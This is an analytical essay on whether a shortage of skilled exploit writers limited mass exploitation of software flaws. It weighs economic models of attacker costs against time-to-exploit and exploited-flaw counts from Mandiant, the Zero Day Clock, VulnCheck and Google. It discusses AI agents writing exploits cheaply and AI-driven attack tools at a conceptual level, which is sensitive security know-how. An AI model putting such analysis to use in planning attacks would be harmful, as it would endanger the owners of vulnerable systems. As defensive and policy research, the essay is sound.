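The RAND figures give a rough sense of scale. A professional who needs about three weeks for each exploit can write around 17 a year, and probably fewer, because the slowest cases take so long. Even a hundred such people could cover only a small part of the tens of thousands of flaws that researchers and vendors disclose each year.

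### Flaws that nobody bothered with

Anyone who can write only 17 exploits a year will choose flaws in software that many people use. Murphy and Stone say attackers exploit a flaw if they expect to earn more than they spend. Lower costs should therefore lead them to exploit flaws that used to be a waste of time.

Suppose an exploit writer costs $2,000 a week and needs three weeks, and each hijacked machine earns $5 from cryptomining before its owner cleans it up. Ignoring other costs, the exploit breaks even at 1,200 machines. If an AI system can write it for $150, it breaks even at 30. Botnet modules could not lower that threshold, because they reduce only the cost of using an exploit that has already been written.

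The $150 figure has some basis in fact. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), the security researcher Sean Heelan reports that AI agents wrote exploits for a new flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code, and that the hardest task cost about $150. Exploits for larger programs could cost far more. Heelan notes that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the equivalent part of a web browser.

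Heelan expects that a group's token budget, rather than the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit its attacks. Tokens are the small units of text that AI models read and write, and providers charge by the token. Exploit writing suits AI agents because an agent can try thousands of ideas on its own copy of the software and check each one by seeing whether the program does something it should not. Once an agent can do both without a person, a group can get more exploits by buying more tokens. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* similarly argues that AI pushes the price of an expert's attention close to zero.

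Heelan was almost certain that an agent could produce working exploits for the built-in software of a huge number of routers, cameras and similar devices with less than a week of work. He proposed this as a test but had not run it. If he is right, botnet operators could have far more exploits than RondoDox's 80 or 90.

More exploits need not mean many more victims. At $5 a machine, an attacker would spend $150 to earn $500 from a flaw in software with 100 exposed installations, and would need about 3,600 such flaws to reach as many machines as Code Red did with one. The neglected flaws matter much more if each machine is valuable, as it might be when a specialised program runs in only a few hundred hospitals or factories. But cryptomining is then the wrong comparison, and the attacker has to do more with each victim.

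The prediction concerns the number of distinct flaws that attackers exploit, not the share of disclosed flaws. AI also helps researchers find flaws, so the number disclosed may grow faster than the number exploited. The share exploited could then fall even as attackers used more flaws than ever.

### Targets that differ

Conficker's list of Windows editions and RondoDox's method of trying everything do little against a server that nobody anticipated. Somebody has to adapt the exploit, and Ablon and Bogart list adaptation to several versions of a program among the costs that can sharply raise an exploit's price.

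Murphy and Stone expect AI to "tailor the exploit as needed for each" vulnerable organisation. They describe only the start of this process, in which an AI system sends a server harmless or malformed requests and infers from the replies and error messages which version is running. It could then set up a copy of that version, find out why the exploit fails there, correct it and try the real server again. A person can do this too, but hardly for each of several thousand servers.

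The first part of that loop is less well supported than the second. Heelan warns that AI's success at offline search is weak evidence of how it will do on tasks where one wrong move ends the attempt, such as breaking into a live system. A bad guess may crash the service or alert the owner. An attacker can avoid some of that risk by rehearsing on a copy, if the software is available and the owner has not customised it much.

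A failed attempt matters less in mass exploitation than it does for a spy with one target. The attacker still has thousands of other servers to try, and the failure may even help an AI system correct the next attempt, unless a defender recognises the attack and shares a way to block it. The claim that AI removes steps automation never covered seems most plausible for business software that exists in many versions but that anybody can download and test. PaperCut's print-management software, which attackers exploited in 2023 and again in 2026, roughly fits that description.

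### Running the campaign

Even with a reliable exploit, someone has to decide which servers to attack first, notice when a whole group of them stops responding, and choose whether to repair the exploit or give up. A script can retry a failed connection, but only for reasons its author foresaw.

Murphy and Stone think AI can combine scan results with public records to sort likely targets quickly. Some attackers already use AI for part of this work. Google has found state-backed groups from China, Iran and North Korea using its Gemini model to gather details of their targets' networks. Schneier, Adkins and Evron give examples from later stages. Criminals have used a kit called HexStrike-AI to create agents that scan networks, break in and stay there. Villager, a tool from a Chinese company, uses the DeepSeek model to automate whole sequences of attack steps. These examples show that such tools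 exist and that some criminals use them, but not how often the tools succeed or how many people they replace.

Heelan is more cautious here than about exploit writing, because a campaign takes place on live networks. He suggested watching for signs that AI is replacing the engineers who keep large online services running. Like intruders, they work on live systems where one mistake can be disastrous, so an AI that could replace them could probably do much of an intruder's work. In January 2026, he knew of no company that had fully automated the engineers' job.

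If the claim is true, people with little training should also be able to run campaigns. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) starts with L0pht, a group of hackers who told the US Senate in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier writes that doing such damage required skill at the time. Then "script kiddies", people who understood little about computers, began using tools that others had written, and the number of possible attackers grew. Schneier thinks AI is now widening this gap between skill and ability much faster. He also worries that people without long professional training have not absorbed its ethics.

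Schneier's history gives the first view considerable support, because it dates the separation of skill from ability to decades before AI. An anonymous reader made a sharper objection beneath the essay, that a defence that stops one script kiddie stops them all. That is right if they all use the same script, because a thousand people with one exploit can break into no more machines than one person could. But if AI lets each of them produce a different exploit, or repair one that a defence has blocked, more attackers can break into more machines. Schneier also says that skilled people still get better results from AI systems.

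### Cheaper, or newly possible?

A sceptic can reply that AI has only made attacks easier, since capable people could always study a patch, weaponise an obscure flaw or debug an exploit on an unfamiliar server.

This is true, but it doesn't settle whether the work was a bottleneck. A step can hold back attacks without being impossible if it costs more than the attack would earn. In the cryptomining example, a capable exploit writer could have exploited the flaw with 100 installations at any time, but would have lost $5,500. Schneier, Adkins and Evron make the related argument that AI doesn't have to beat people at everything, only to excel at speed, scale, scope or sophistication. For example, an exploit no better than an expert's does more damage if it arrives before the patch.

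Attackers also risk arrest. Murphy and Stone argue that investigators often identify attackers by their habits and by code they have used before, and that AI-written attacks will leave fewer such clues. More people may then be willing to try, including some who already had the skill.

The objection is much stronger against the idea that a shortage of labour limited every kind of attack. Murphy and Stone say that people had to take part in most steps of an attack, but concede in a footnote that worms are an obvious exception where many machines share the same flaw. That exception covers much of the history of mass exploitation. Code Red's author spent only seconds of work on each victim, and eliminating that work would have led to almost no extra infections. AI can save attackers much more by reducing the work required for each additional flaw and variant, which older automation left almost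 unchanged.

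## The view that profit and follow-up work were the real limits

The Witty worm earned its author nothing, and hardly anybody copied it. People who hold the third view think most known flaws similarly go unattacked because an attack would cost more than it brought in, even for someone with the skill to carry it out. They count all of the attacker's costs, the largest of which often come after the exploit has worked.

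### Profitable once, unprofitable on average

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examines why fewer than 5 per cent of the internet's two billion users had an account hijacked each year, even though most users ignored most security advice. Two of its examples involve known flaws. Fewer than 40 per cent of system administrators had installed a long-available patch against Slapper, a worm that attacked web servers, but the worm never did the damage it could have done. Nearly half of the servers that translate internet names into addresses were still unpatched when the researcher Dan Kaminsky disclosed a serious flaw in them, but in practice nothing happened.

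They argue that a mass attacker pays to attack everybody but earns only from the people on whom the attack works. The expected return from each person is the chance of success times the gain, reduced by the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud. The attacker's expected profit is the sum of these returns minus the cost of reaching everyone. An attack that would make money from a particular victim can therefore still lose money overall.

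They illustrate this with people who use their dog's name as a banking password. Suppose 1 per cent of people do so, and a program can find the dog's name online for 1 per cent and the bank username for 1 per cent. One attempt in a million then opens an account. If 100 attackers try this, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money, so an account holding $100 earns each attacker a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked. The few people who do use their dog's name are safe because too few others do to make the attack worthwhile. In the same way, someone running an obscure program with a serious flaw may be safe because so few others run it.

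The comparison with software flaws is imperfect. A password thief finds out who is vulnerable only by trying, and wastes effort on every failure. An attacker with an exploit can often scan the internet and see, with little effort, which servers run the vulnerable version. Florêncio and Herley also left out spies, vandals and attacks on companies. Their argument applies better to how much money an attacker can get from each server, which a scan doesn't reveal.

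### The cost of each victim

A year earlier, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) had divided attacks by how their costs grow. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it targets. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* gives the example of phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into handing over passwords. Once the equipment is in place, sending ten million emails costs little more than sending five million. A targeted attack requires work on every victim, so the attacker reaches far fewer people and has to choose ones worth more than average. Such people are rare. According to Herley, fewer than 2 per cent of Americans had above-average wealth, because a few very rich people pull up the average.

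Mass exploitation usually combines a scalable scan and exploit with targeted follow-up. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Herley describes the same combination in the "Nigerian prince" fraud, which starts with cheap mass email and then requires one person to patiently manipulate another.

The paper argues that turning access into money is "a lot harder than it looks". Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs money mules, people who receive the stolen money and send it on irreversibly. Each mule is good for only one or two transfers, so the number of mules limits the thief's income, even with thousands of stolen passwords. Infected computers were also worth little. Criminals paid about $100 to $180 per thousand computers in developed countries. At those prices, all 359,000 machines that Code Red infected would have sold for between $36,000 and $65,000.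 A botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

Attackers also have to sort good victims from bad ones. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, found that as worthwhile victims become rarer, the share of them that an attacker can profitably pursue drops dramatically. In the later paper's example, one target in 10,000 is worthwhile and one attempt in 20 must succeed for the attack to be profitable. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest, and few signs are that distinctive. A gang with 10,000 footholds has the same problem if only a handful lead to anything valuable.

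These papers mostly concern consumers, and their treatment of ransomware is outdated. Herley mentions it only as one more possible way to earn money from infected computers. Ransomware gangs later discovered that a company that can't operate will pay far more than a person who has lost some photographs. Extorting companies raised the gain per victim without requiring better exploits, which fits Herley's framework but undermines his doubts about how much money attackers could make.

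### Attackers who avoid work

If new exploits take effort and old ones still earn money, attackers should keep using the old ones. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) turned this idea into a mathematical model and tested it in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*. They wanted to explain why web attackers used only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases.

The model assumes that making an exploit has a large one-off cost, while keeping it in use costs almost nothing. Each vulnerable machine brings in some revenue, and the number of vulnerable machines shrinks at a steady rate as owners patch. Because mass attackers mostly take their exploits from a shared pool, the model treats attackers with similar aims as one. This attacker has to decide how long to wait before adding a new exploit. The answer is

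T = (1/δ) × log [ C/r − A × δ/(λ + δ) ]

where T is the wait, C the cost of the new exploit, r the revenue per machine, A the number of machines that the new exploit adds, λ the rate at which owners patch, and δ the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. C/r is the number of machines needed to repay the cost. A more expensive exploit lengthens the wait, and one that reaches many new machines shortens it. If the new flaw is in the same version of the same program as the old one, A is close to zero. So the model predicts that attackers will usually stick to one exploit per software version.

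Allodi and colleagues tested the model on data from the security company Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years each. The data contain about 2.3 million records, each of which pairs an earlier attack with a later one and gives the number of days between them. The paper's subtitle calls these "two million attack signatures", but a signature is the pattern by which security software recognises an attack, and there were only 1,573 different ones. The researchers dropped 112 of these signatures because each could refer to several flaws.

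Attackers kept using old exploits for a long time. When two attacks were 1,000 days apart, the second still used the same exploit in about 20 per cent of cases. A computer became more likely to face an attack on a new flaw than on the old one only after roughly 800 days. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, put an exploit's life at two years. Attackers also preferred flaws that were easy to exploit and, with one exception, used a single flaw per software version.

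The exception was Internet Explorer 7. Attackers used two of its flaws, although the second gave them access to no new machines. The published exploits for the two were almost identical, with little more than the variable names changed, so the second had taken almost no work to make. Allodi and colleagues treat this as consistent with their model. It is also a small preview of how attackers might use extra exploits, even for machines they can already reach, once AI makes every exploit that easy to make.

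The data can't establish why attackers reused exploits. A worm keeps using the same exploit for years after its author loses interest, without anybody deciding to avoid work. The paper's printed sample of records includes the flaw that the Conficker worm exploited. The statistical model also explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked.

Allodi and colleagues acknowledge a more important alternative, that only a handful of people could write working exploits and they had no time to write more. They doubt this because many sellers with different exploits competed in underground markets, but they admit that testing it would require identifying the exploit writers and watching them work. A shortage of skill therefore explains their evidence nearly as well as attackers' dislike of effort does.

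### Cheaper exploits or cheaper follow-up

A simplified rule, which none of these papers states in this form, makes it easier to compare the two kinds of cost. A new exploit is worth making if

n × p × (v − f) > C

where n is the number of systems it newly brings within reach, p the chance of success on each, v the gain per victim, f the cost of following up on each victim, and C the cost of making the exploit. When victims differ in value, the attacker pursues only those for whom v is greater than f, and adds up the profit from them.

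Suppose 10,000 exposed servers run a popular product and 40 run an obscure one. One owner in ten is a larger company that would bring the attacker $3,000, and the others would bring $500 each. The exploit works half the time, and following up costs $1,000 per victim. As in the earlier cryptomining example, an expert's exploit costs $6,000 and an AI system's costs $150. The other numbers are invented.

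With the expert's exploit, the attacker can make a profit of about $1 million by pursuing 500 larger companies through the popular product. Pursuing the 9,000 small owners would lose the attacker $500 each. The obscure product has only four larger owners, of whom two would fall victim, and the $4,000 they bring in doesn't cover the cost of the exploit.

| What changes | Victims pursued, popular product | Victims pursued, obscure product |
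|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 0 |
| The exploit's cost falls from $6,000 to $150 | 500 | 2 |
| Follow-up falls from $1,000 to $100 per victim | 5,000 | 20 |
| Both costs fall | 5,000 | 20 |

The cheaper exploit adds only two victims, while cheaper follow-up work adds 4,520 because small owners become worth pursuing. Cheaper follow-up work also makes the obscure product profitable to attack, even with an exploit that costs $6,000.

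This appears to strongly support the third view, but the result depends on how many obscure products there are. If 2,250 more products resembled the obscure one, cheaper exploits alone would add 4,500 victims. That many products isn't an absurd assumption given how many flaws researchers disclose, but nobody has a reliable count of the flaws that would let an outsider reach something worth taking.

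Cheaper exploits also attract competitors. If several gangs break into the same server, they may have to share whatever the owner can pay, as with the 100 password thieves. Each gang's gain per victim then falls along with its costs. There is less competition over neglected products at first, because fewer attackers are looking at them.

### Dull work and long queues

Criminals can't hire as freely as companies, and much of the work they need people for is tedious. They may not always be able to pay for more follow-up work, though the rule assumes they can.

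Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, studied the people who run services that other criminals rent, such as botnets, hosting for criminal websites, and "stresser" services that knock websites offline for a fee. PortSwigger's *Life on the wild side is often tedious* reports that the researchers drew on interviews with operators and staff, existing case studies and forum messages, and that boredom, burnout and low pay were common.

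Much of the work is customer support and system administration. The operators try to keep customers satisfied, avoid the police, find a new host when one bans them, and enforce their own rules on how customers use the service. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), the researchers' summary on their group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, says this is rather different from developing exploits. It compares the workers to low-level drug dealers who live with their parents and hope for something better.

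A later post, *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, says that renting such services can reduce the skill a customer needs to almost nothing. This supports the first view too, as the exploit kits did. But somebody still had to answer the customers and repair the servers. The tedium of this work doesn't prove that a shortage of workers prevented attacks, because others may replace the operators who burn out, but AI could plausibly take it over without writing any exploits.

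The best-known sign that criminals can break into organisations faster than they can extort them is the Cl0p gang's 2023 theft of data from users of MOVEit Transfer, a program companies use to send large files. In late May the gang exploited a zero-day in the program, and the number of affected organisations is usually put at more than 2,000. Cl0p copied their files without encrypting anything, which kept the work on each server short. It then posted a notice on its website telling victims to get in touch by a deadline in mid-June, whereas extortionists normally contact their victims themselves.

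Contacting so many organisations one by one would have taken a lot of labour, but the notice is only indirect evidence that labour was short. Cl0p may simply have found an easier way to extort people, or may not have known whose data it had, since many organisations lost data through a supplier. Most victims seem not to have paid, while a few may have paid very large sums. The case shows what a gang did when one exploit gave it far more victims than it could handle in the usual way, but because the flaw was a zero-day, it is not evidence of how hard known flaws are to exploit.

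That way of working also shows a limit of the third view, because attackers could lower the cost per victim by changing how they ran their business, before AI could do any of the work for them.

### When labour becomes cheap

The economic view explains neglected flaws well, but perhaps too easily, because an attack can be unprofitable either when it would earn little or when an exploit writer would charge a lot. If exploit writers are expensive because few people can do the work, the shortage of skill that Murphy and Stone describe is part of the attack's cost, C. The two views disagree only when the attack would be unprofitable even with a free exploit, as it would be against the small owners in the example.

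Some evidence suggests that know-how affected how soon attacks spread. Ransbotham and Mitra (2013), in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found that attacks spread faster and reached more of the target systems when a signature for recognising them was public. They inferred that signatures contain information attackers can use to build tools. Security companies probably write signatures first for the flaws they expect attackers to use, which could account for part of the effect. Even so, the result fits poorly with the view that attackers had all the technical knowledge they wanted and lacked only a reason to act.

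People who accept the third view should worry about AI if it lowers the cost of attacks, even though the view denies that writing exploits was the main obstacle. In the model that Allodi and colleagues built, an attacker whose exploits cost nothing becomes the "all-powerful" attacker of traditional security theory, who may use any flaw at any time, however little it adds. Herley makes a similar argument about attacks in general. If they cost nothing, criminals would attack every target continuously and use up every profitable opportunity at once. Because this doesn't happen, he concludes that costs hold attackers back.

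AI would matter most if it did the follow-up work. Herley points out that some defences work by making scalable attacks non-scalable. One arranges each computer's memory differently, so that an exploit can't rely on fixed addresses. Such defences work because attention to each target is expensive. If AI could provide that attention for a few cents per target, the total cost would still grow with the number of victims, so the attack wouldn't be scalable in Herley's strict sense, but the difference would hardly matter to the attacker.

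An AI system can do some of the follow-up work, such as sorting stolen files or writing to a victim, but a thief who steals from bank accounts still needs money mules to receive the funds, and a company with good backups may refuse to pay however persuasive the message is. Criminals also still have to trust their partners and risk arrest. If these were the real limits, even an AI that could attack a whole network unaided would leave attackers with more access than they could sell.

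### Where the three views part

The views give different answers to questions that evidence can at least partly settle.

| Question | Automation was enough | AI replaces skilled work | Profit and follow-up were the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do attackers ignore most known flaws? | The exploits they have already reach plenty of machines | Too few people can write exploits | Most flaws offer too little profit |
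| What happens when exploits become cheap? | Very little | Attacks start sooner and use more flaws | Attackers add the flaws that now pay, but often can't follow up |
| Does it matter if an exploit fails on unusual systems? | Rarely, because there are enough ordinary ones | Yes, and AI can adapt it | Only if the owners are worth the effort |
| Which AI ability would add most harm? | None that writes or spreads exploits | Writing and adapting exploits | Working through networks and getting paid |

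Earlier attacks don't show whether the second or third view is right, because both predict that attackers will exploit more flaws once exploits are easy to get. A rise in the number of exploited flaws would count mainly against the first view. Choosing between the other two requires knowing whether attackers went on to steal from or extort the additional victims, or left them alone after breaking in, as they did with some PaperCut servers.

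## Whether writing exploits ever held attackers back: timing and counts

If a shortage of exploits held attackers back, AI tools that write exploits should lead to earlier attacks and to attacks on more flaws. Several organisations publish figures on the timing of attacks and the number of flaws attacked. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes the most quoted figure, an average time to exploit that fell from 63 days in 2018 to −7 days in 2025. Most of that fall probably has causes other than attackers turning patches into exploits faster.

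### Mandiant's average

| Period | Average time from patch to first known attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days |

The values up to 2023 appear in SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, and the last two in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

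Mandiant looks only at flaws it knows attackers exploited. Attackers first used 97 of the 138 flaws in its 2023 sample as zero-days and the other 41 after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Many of the dates are rough because companies often don't disclose when the first attack happened, or give only the month or quarter, according to CPO Magazine. *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher's (2026) summary of Mandiant's annual report, calls the 2025 figure an estimate.

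Only zero-days can make the average negative, because an attack on a patched flaw counts as zero days or more, however fast the attacker wrote the exploit. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and one flaw 100 days before it, the average would be −7.3 days, even though most of the attacks began after the patch. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), another Mandiant publication, takes the −7 to mean that flaws are "often exploited a week before a patch even exists", but that doesn't follow from an average.

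Some people quote Mandiant's 2025 average without the minus sign, as "under seven days", which turns a week before the patch into a week after it. Figures of 44 days and 10 hours also circulate, but neither is Mandiant's average for 2025. The 44-day figure falls between its averages for 2018–19 and 2021–22, so it could only describe an earlier period. The 10-hour figure more likely comes from the Zero Day Clock, a separate project.

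Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, quotes Google's figures for known flaws alone: attackers exploited 12 per cent within a day of the patch, 29 per cent within a week and 56 per cent within a month. Those shares match 5, 12 and 23 out of 41, so they presumably come from the 2023 sample. They are shares of the known flaws that attackers exploited, although Gerlach's wording implies that they are shares of all patched flaws. So a few attackers already needed no more than a day in 2023, while 18 of the 41 flaws went more than a month without a known attack. Either slow exploit writing or a lack of interest could explain that delay.

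Most of the decline happened too early for AI to have caused it. The average had already fallen by 58 of the 70 days by 2023, before the release of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Either Murphy or Stone used that model to write exploits from published descriptions.

A growing proportion of zero-days doesn't explain the later fall either, from 5 days to −7. Zero-days made up 70 per cent of the 2023 sample, and Google's 90 zero-days were 71 per cent of the 127 exploited flaws in 2025. Google's zero-day count fell from 100 in 2023 to 78 in 2024, then rose to 90 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. If Mandiant's average covers roughly the same flaws as these counts, the 12-day fall could mean that attackers exploited known flaws about 41 days sooner on average, or that they started using zero-days about 17 days earlier relative to the patch.

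The 41 days are hard to believe, because attackers were already exploiting over half of these known flaws within a month in 2023 and would have had to exploit almost all of them immediately by 2025. Most of the change probably comes from longer zero-day campaigns, or from investigators tracing such campaigns further back. Kutscher doesn't attribute the change to AI, and writes that Mandiant does not consider the 2025 breaches the direct result of AI.

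The average also counts only the first attacker to exploit each flaw. The three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 all began as zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least two groups exploited the Microsoft flaw, in SharePoint, before the patch, and three more did afterwards. Those three were exploiting a known flaw, but their attacks don't affect the average. Mass exploitation usually includes many such latecomers.

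### The Zero Day Clock

The Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, has a larger sample than Mandiant's and shows an even steeper fall. Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* attributes that fall to AI. The figures below are the project's own, from its *Independent Reproducibility Guide*, as of May 2026.

| Year in the CVE number | Average, days | Median, days | Exploited on or before the day of publication | Exploited flaws |
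|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 830 | 771 | 19% | 273 |
| 2020 | 487 | 231 | 23% | 359 |
| 2022 | 263 | 68 | 34% | 450 |
| 2023 | 127 | 5.3 | 42% | 505 |
| 2024 | 53 | 0.5 | 48% | 620 |
| 2025 | 21 | 0 | 54% | 483 |
| 2026 | 2.4 | 0 | 68% | 44 |

The recent values are too low because late attacks on recent flaws haven't happened yet. By 11 May 2026, when the project last audited its figures, attackers had had about eight years to exploit a flaw from 2018, but at most 495 days to exploit one published in 2025. The median for 2025 therefore could not have reached 771 days.

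The early values are too high because the project often dates an attack by the day somebody added the flaw to a list of exploited flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which keeps the best-known list, started it only in November 2021. A flaw from mid-2018 that CISA listed at the launch would seem to have taken more than three years to exploit, even if attackers had used it in its first week. For older flaws without a good attack date, the project uses the date exploit code appeared, which shortens the apparent delay but measures a different event.

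In *Zero Day Clock – All The Pieces Matter*, Jericho (2026) likes the Zero Day Clock project but thinks its chart mainly shows skewed data. Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with the project's sources. The main complaint is that the project starts counting when a flaw's CVE record appears, which can be long after the flaw became public. For example, one record with a 1999 number describes a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that people had known about since 1983. If a software maker patches a flaw on 1 March, attackers exploit it on 4 March and the CVE record appears on 10 March, the project shows an attack six days before disclosure, although it came three days after the patch.

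The same problem inflates the project's number of zero-days, as does its practice of counting every flaw that attackers exploited on the day of publication as a zero-day. Jericho found 320 zero-days for 2024 on the site, compared with 89 in VulnDB. Google counted 78.

The value for 2026 has changed a lot. It was under 20 hours in April in Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing*, 2.4 days in the May table, −8 hours on 23 July in a report by IT Brief UK (2026), and −23 hours when Gerlach wrote in August. Late attacks could still make it positive, although Gerlach, who admits that many of this year's are still to come, says they can't. If attackers exploit six flaws three days before publication and four others 100 days after it, the average is −3 days until the late attacks arrive and 38 days afterwards.

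The project also uses its yearly values to make forecasts, among them an average of one minute in 2028. According to the site's description of its method, the forecasts come from the curve

time to exploit = a × e^(−b × (year − 2018))

where a and b are constants chosen to fit the data. With a positive starting value, such a curve approaches zero but never crosses it, so the negative averages of July and August already contradict the model. A good fit to the earlier years doesn't count for much either, since the missing late attacks would produce a downward curve even if attackers had never changed their pace.

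### The same list with a different result

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploits, maintains one of the lists behind the Zero Day Clock. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a median of 120 days for 2025, while the Clock gives zero. Most of the difference comes from how they group the flaws. VulnCheck groups them by the year it recorded them as exploited, so an attack first seen in 2025 on a flaw from 2016 counts as a nine-year delay in the 2025 figures. The Clock assigns the same attack to 2016, which it doesn't cover.

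VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. For 116 of them, or 23.43 per cent, there was evidence of an attack on or before the day the CVE record appeared, down from 28.93 per cent in 2025. For another 75 the evidence came within 31 days, and for 148 it came more than a year later.

VulnCheck calculates these percentages only from flaws that somebody has exploited, but they are the source of claims that attackers exploit a quarter or more of flaws within a day of disclosure. VulnCheck's other figures imply that about 35,000 flaws received CVE records in that half-year, so the 116 are equivalent to about one in 300.

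The median age of exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, which CyberScoop (2026) reported as a fall in the average. Attackers may have become faster, but the number of newly published flaws also rose by 45 per cent from one half-year to the next. That gave attackers many more new flaws to choose from, so the typical exploited flaw would be younger even if each exploit took as long to write as before.

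A fairer test counts only exploitation within a fixed time after each flaw is published. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation within 31 days for roughly 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, presumably for the same half of each year. The number of flaws exploited this early barely changed, while the number of new flaws grew enormously.

If a fixed group of exploit writers were already working at full capacity, we would expect the number to stay constant. But AI should have eased the shortage of exploit writers. Either AI had not helped attackers much by June 2026, or something else limited them, such as the number of flaws worth attacking.

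The counts may also have been limited by the capacity of the people who record attacks, rather than that of the attackers. VulnCheck names 79 sources that were first to report an exploited flaw in that half-year. Patchstack was first for 70 flaws and Wordfence for 20, and both specialise in the website software WordPress. VulnCheck links the rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to these companies, which began assigning CVEs to flaws in WordPress plug-ins on a large scale. Attackers may have been exploiting such plug-ins for years before anyone assigned CVEs to the flaws.

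### Google's count

Google found much more growth in its September 2026 analysis. Help Net Security reports that Google recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly averages below are calculated from Google's totals, except the zero-day averages, which Google published as rounded numbers.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
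|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Known flaws | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Flaws that Google rates High Risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Flaws with lower ratings | 8.25 | 8.25 |

Attackers therefore began exploiting about two and a half times as many known flaws a month. Because the figures are rounded, the real number could have anywhere from doubled to slightly more than tripled. This increase is the best evidence in these counts that AI has removed a shortage of exploit writers. However, the counts include only about 53 known flaws in eight months, and Google says only that it is "possible" that AI made the work easier. Zero-days also increased by more than a third, which accounts for three of the seven additional flaws a month, though TechRadar calls that increase marginal.

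All of the growth came from flaws that Google rates High Risk, while attackers exploited other flaws at exactly the same rate in both years. So far, attackers seem to be exploiting more of the obvious targets. Someone who thinks AI makes neglected flaws worth attacking would expect the growth to be among lower-rated flaws, since flaws in an obscure program with a hundred users would seldom be rated High Risk. The ratings may exaggerate the concentration in High Risk flaws if Google raises a flaw's rating after seeing evidence of exploitation.

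The number of flaws disclosed each month also more than doubled between January and August 2026, to 10,740. VulnCheck's figures imply roughly 24,000 new flaws in the second half of 2025. If there were about as many in the first half, the 127 exploited flaws Google counted were about 0.26 per cent of that year's total, compared with 0.23 per cent for the first eight months of 2026. The average number of exploited flaws per month rose by two-thirds between the two periods, while disclosures per month rose by nearly 90 per cent.

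Overall, attackers exploited more flaws but did not quite keep pace with disclosures. For known flaws alone, the exploited share rose slightly, from between 0.06 and 0.08 per cent of disclosures to 0.09 per cent. The 2026 shares will probably rise, because attackers have had only weeks to exploit the flaws disclosed in August. Even so, if writing exploits had been the main obstacle, making them easier to write should have led to a much larger increase.

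Other counts grew less than Google's. CIR Magazine's *AI drives rise in vulnerability disclosures* (2026) reports that the security company Beazley found additions to CISA's list rose by just 10 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The methods attackers used to get into organisations changed little.

AI could also raise the number of exploited flaws without attackers using it, because researchers now find flaws with AI and attackers may have had more useful ones to choose from. Half of the flaws that Google identified as AI finds let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the others. The BeyondTrust flaw that six groups exploited within a week was one of the AI finds.

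VulnCheck's data only weakly support this explanation. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Anthropic reported over 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, but only 126 had become CVEs and attackers had exploited one. Fourteen flaws can't account for much of Google's increase, although many flaws found with AI go unlabelled because CVE records have no standard tag for them.

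### From 0.23 per cent to several per cent

Estimates of how many flaws attackers exploit vary widely, partly because "exploit" can mean an attempt or a confirmed attack. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that somebody will try to exploit a flaw within 30 days. Research behind it has found exploitation activity for several per cent of all published flaws, a share many times larger than Google's.

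| Measure | Share | What counts as exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Google, January–August 2026 | 0.23% | Attacks that Google observed on flaws disclosed in those eight months |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | 1.4% | Additions to its list, whatever the flaw's age, divided by newly published flaws |
| Zero Day Clock | About 1.5% | Flaws from 2018 onwards on a list of exploited flaws |
| Research for EPSS | Several per cent | Recorded attempts at any time in a flaw's life |

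Internet sensors detect exploit attempts from the requests attackers send, but those requests usually don't show whether the attack would have succeeded anywhere. When the operators of RondoDox fire more than 80 exploits at one address, a sensor there may record attempts on all of those flaws, even if it was imitating a device with none of them. EPSS is meant to predict such traffic, which is useful to people deciding what to patch, but it is a much weaker guide to how many flaws lead to break-ins.

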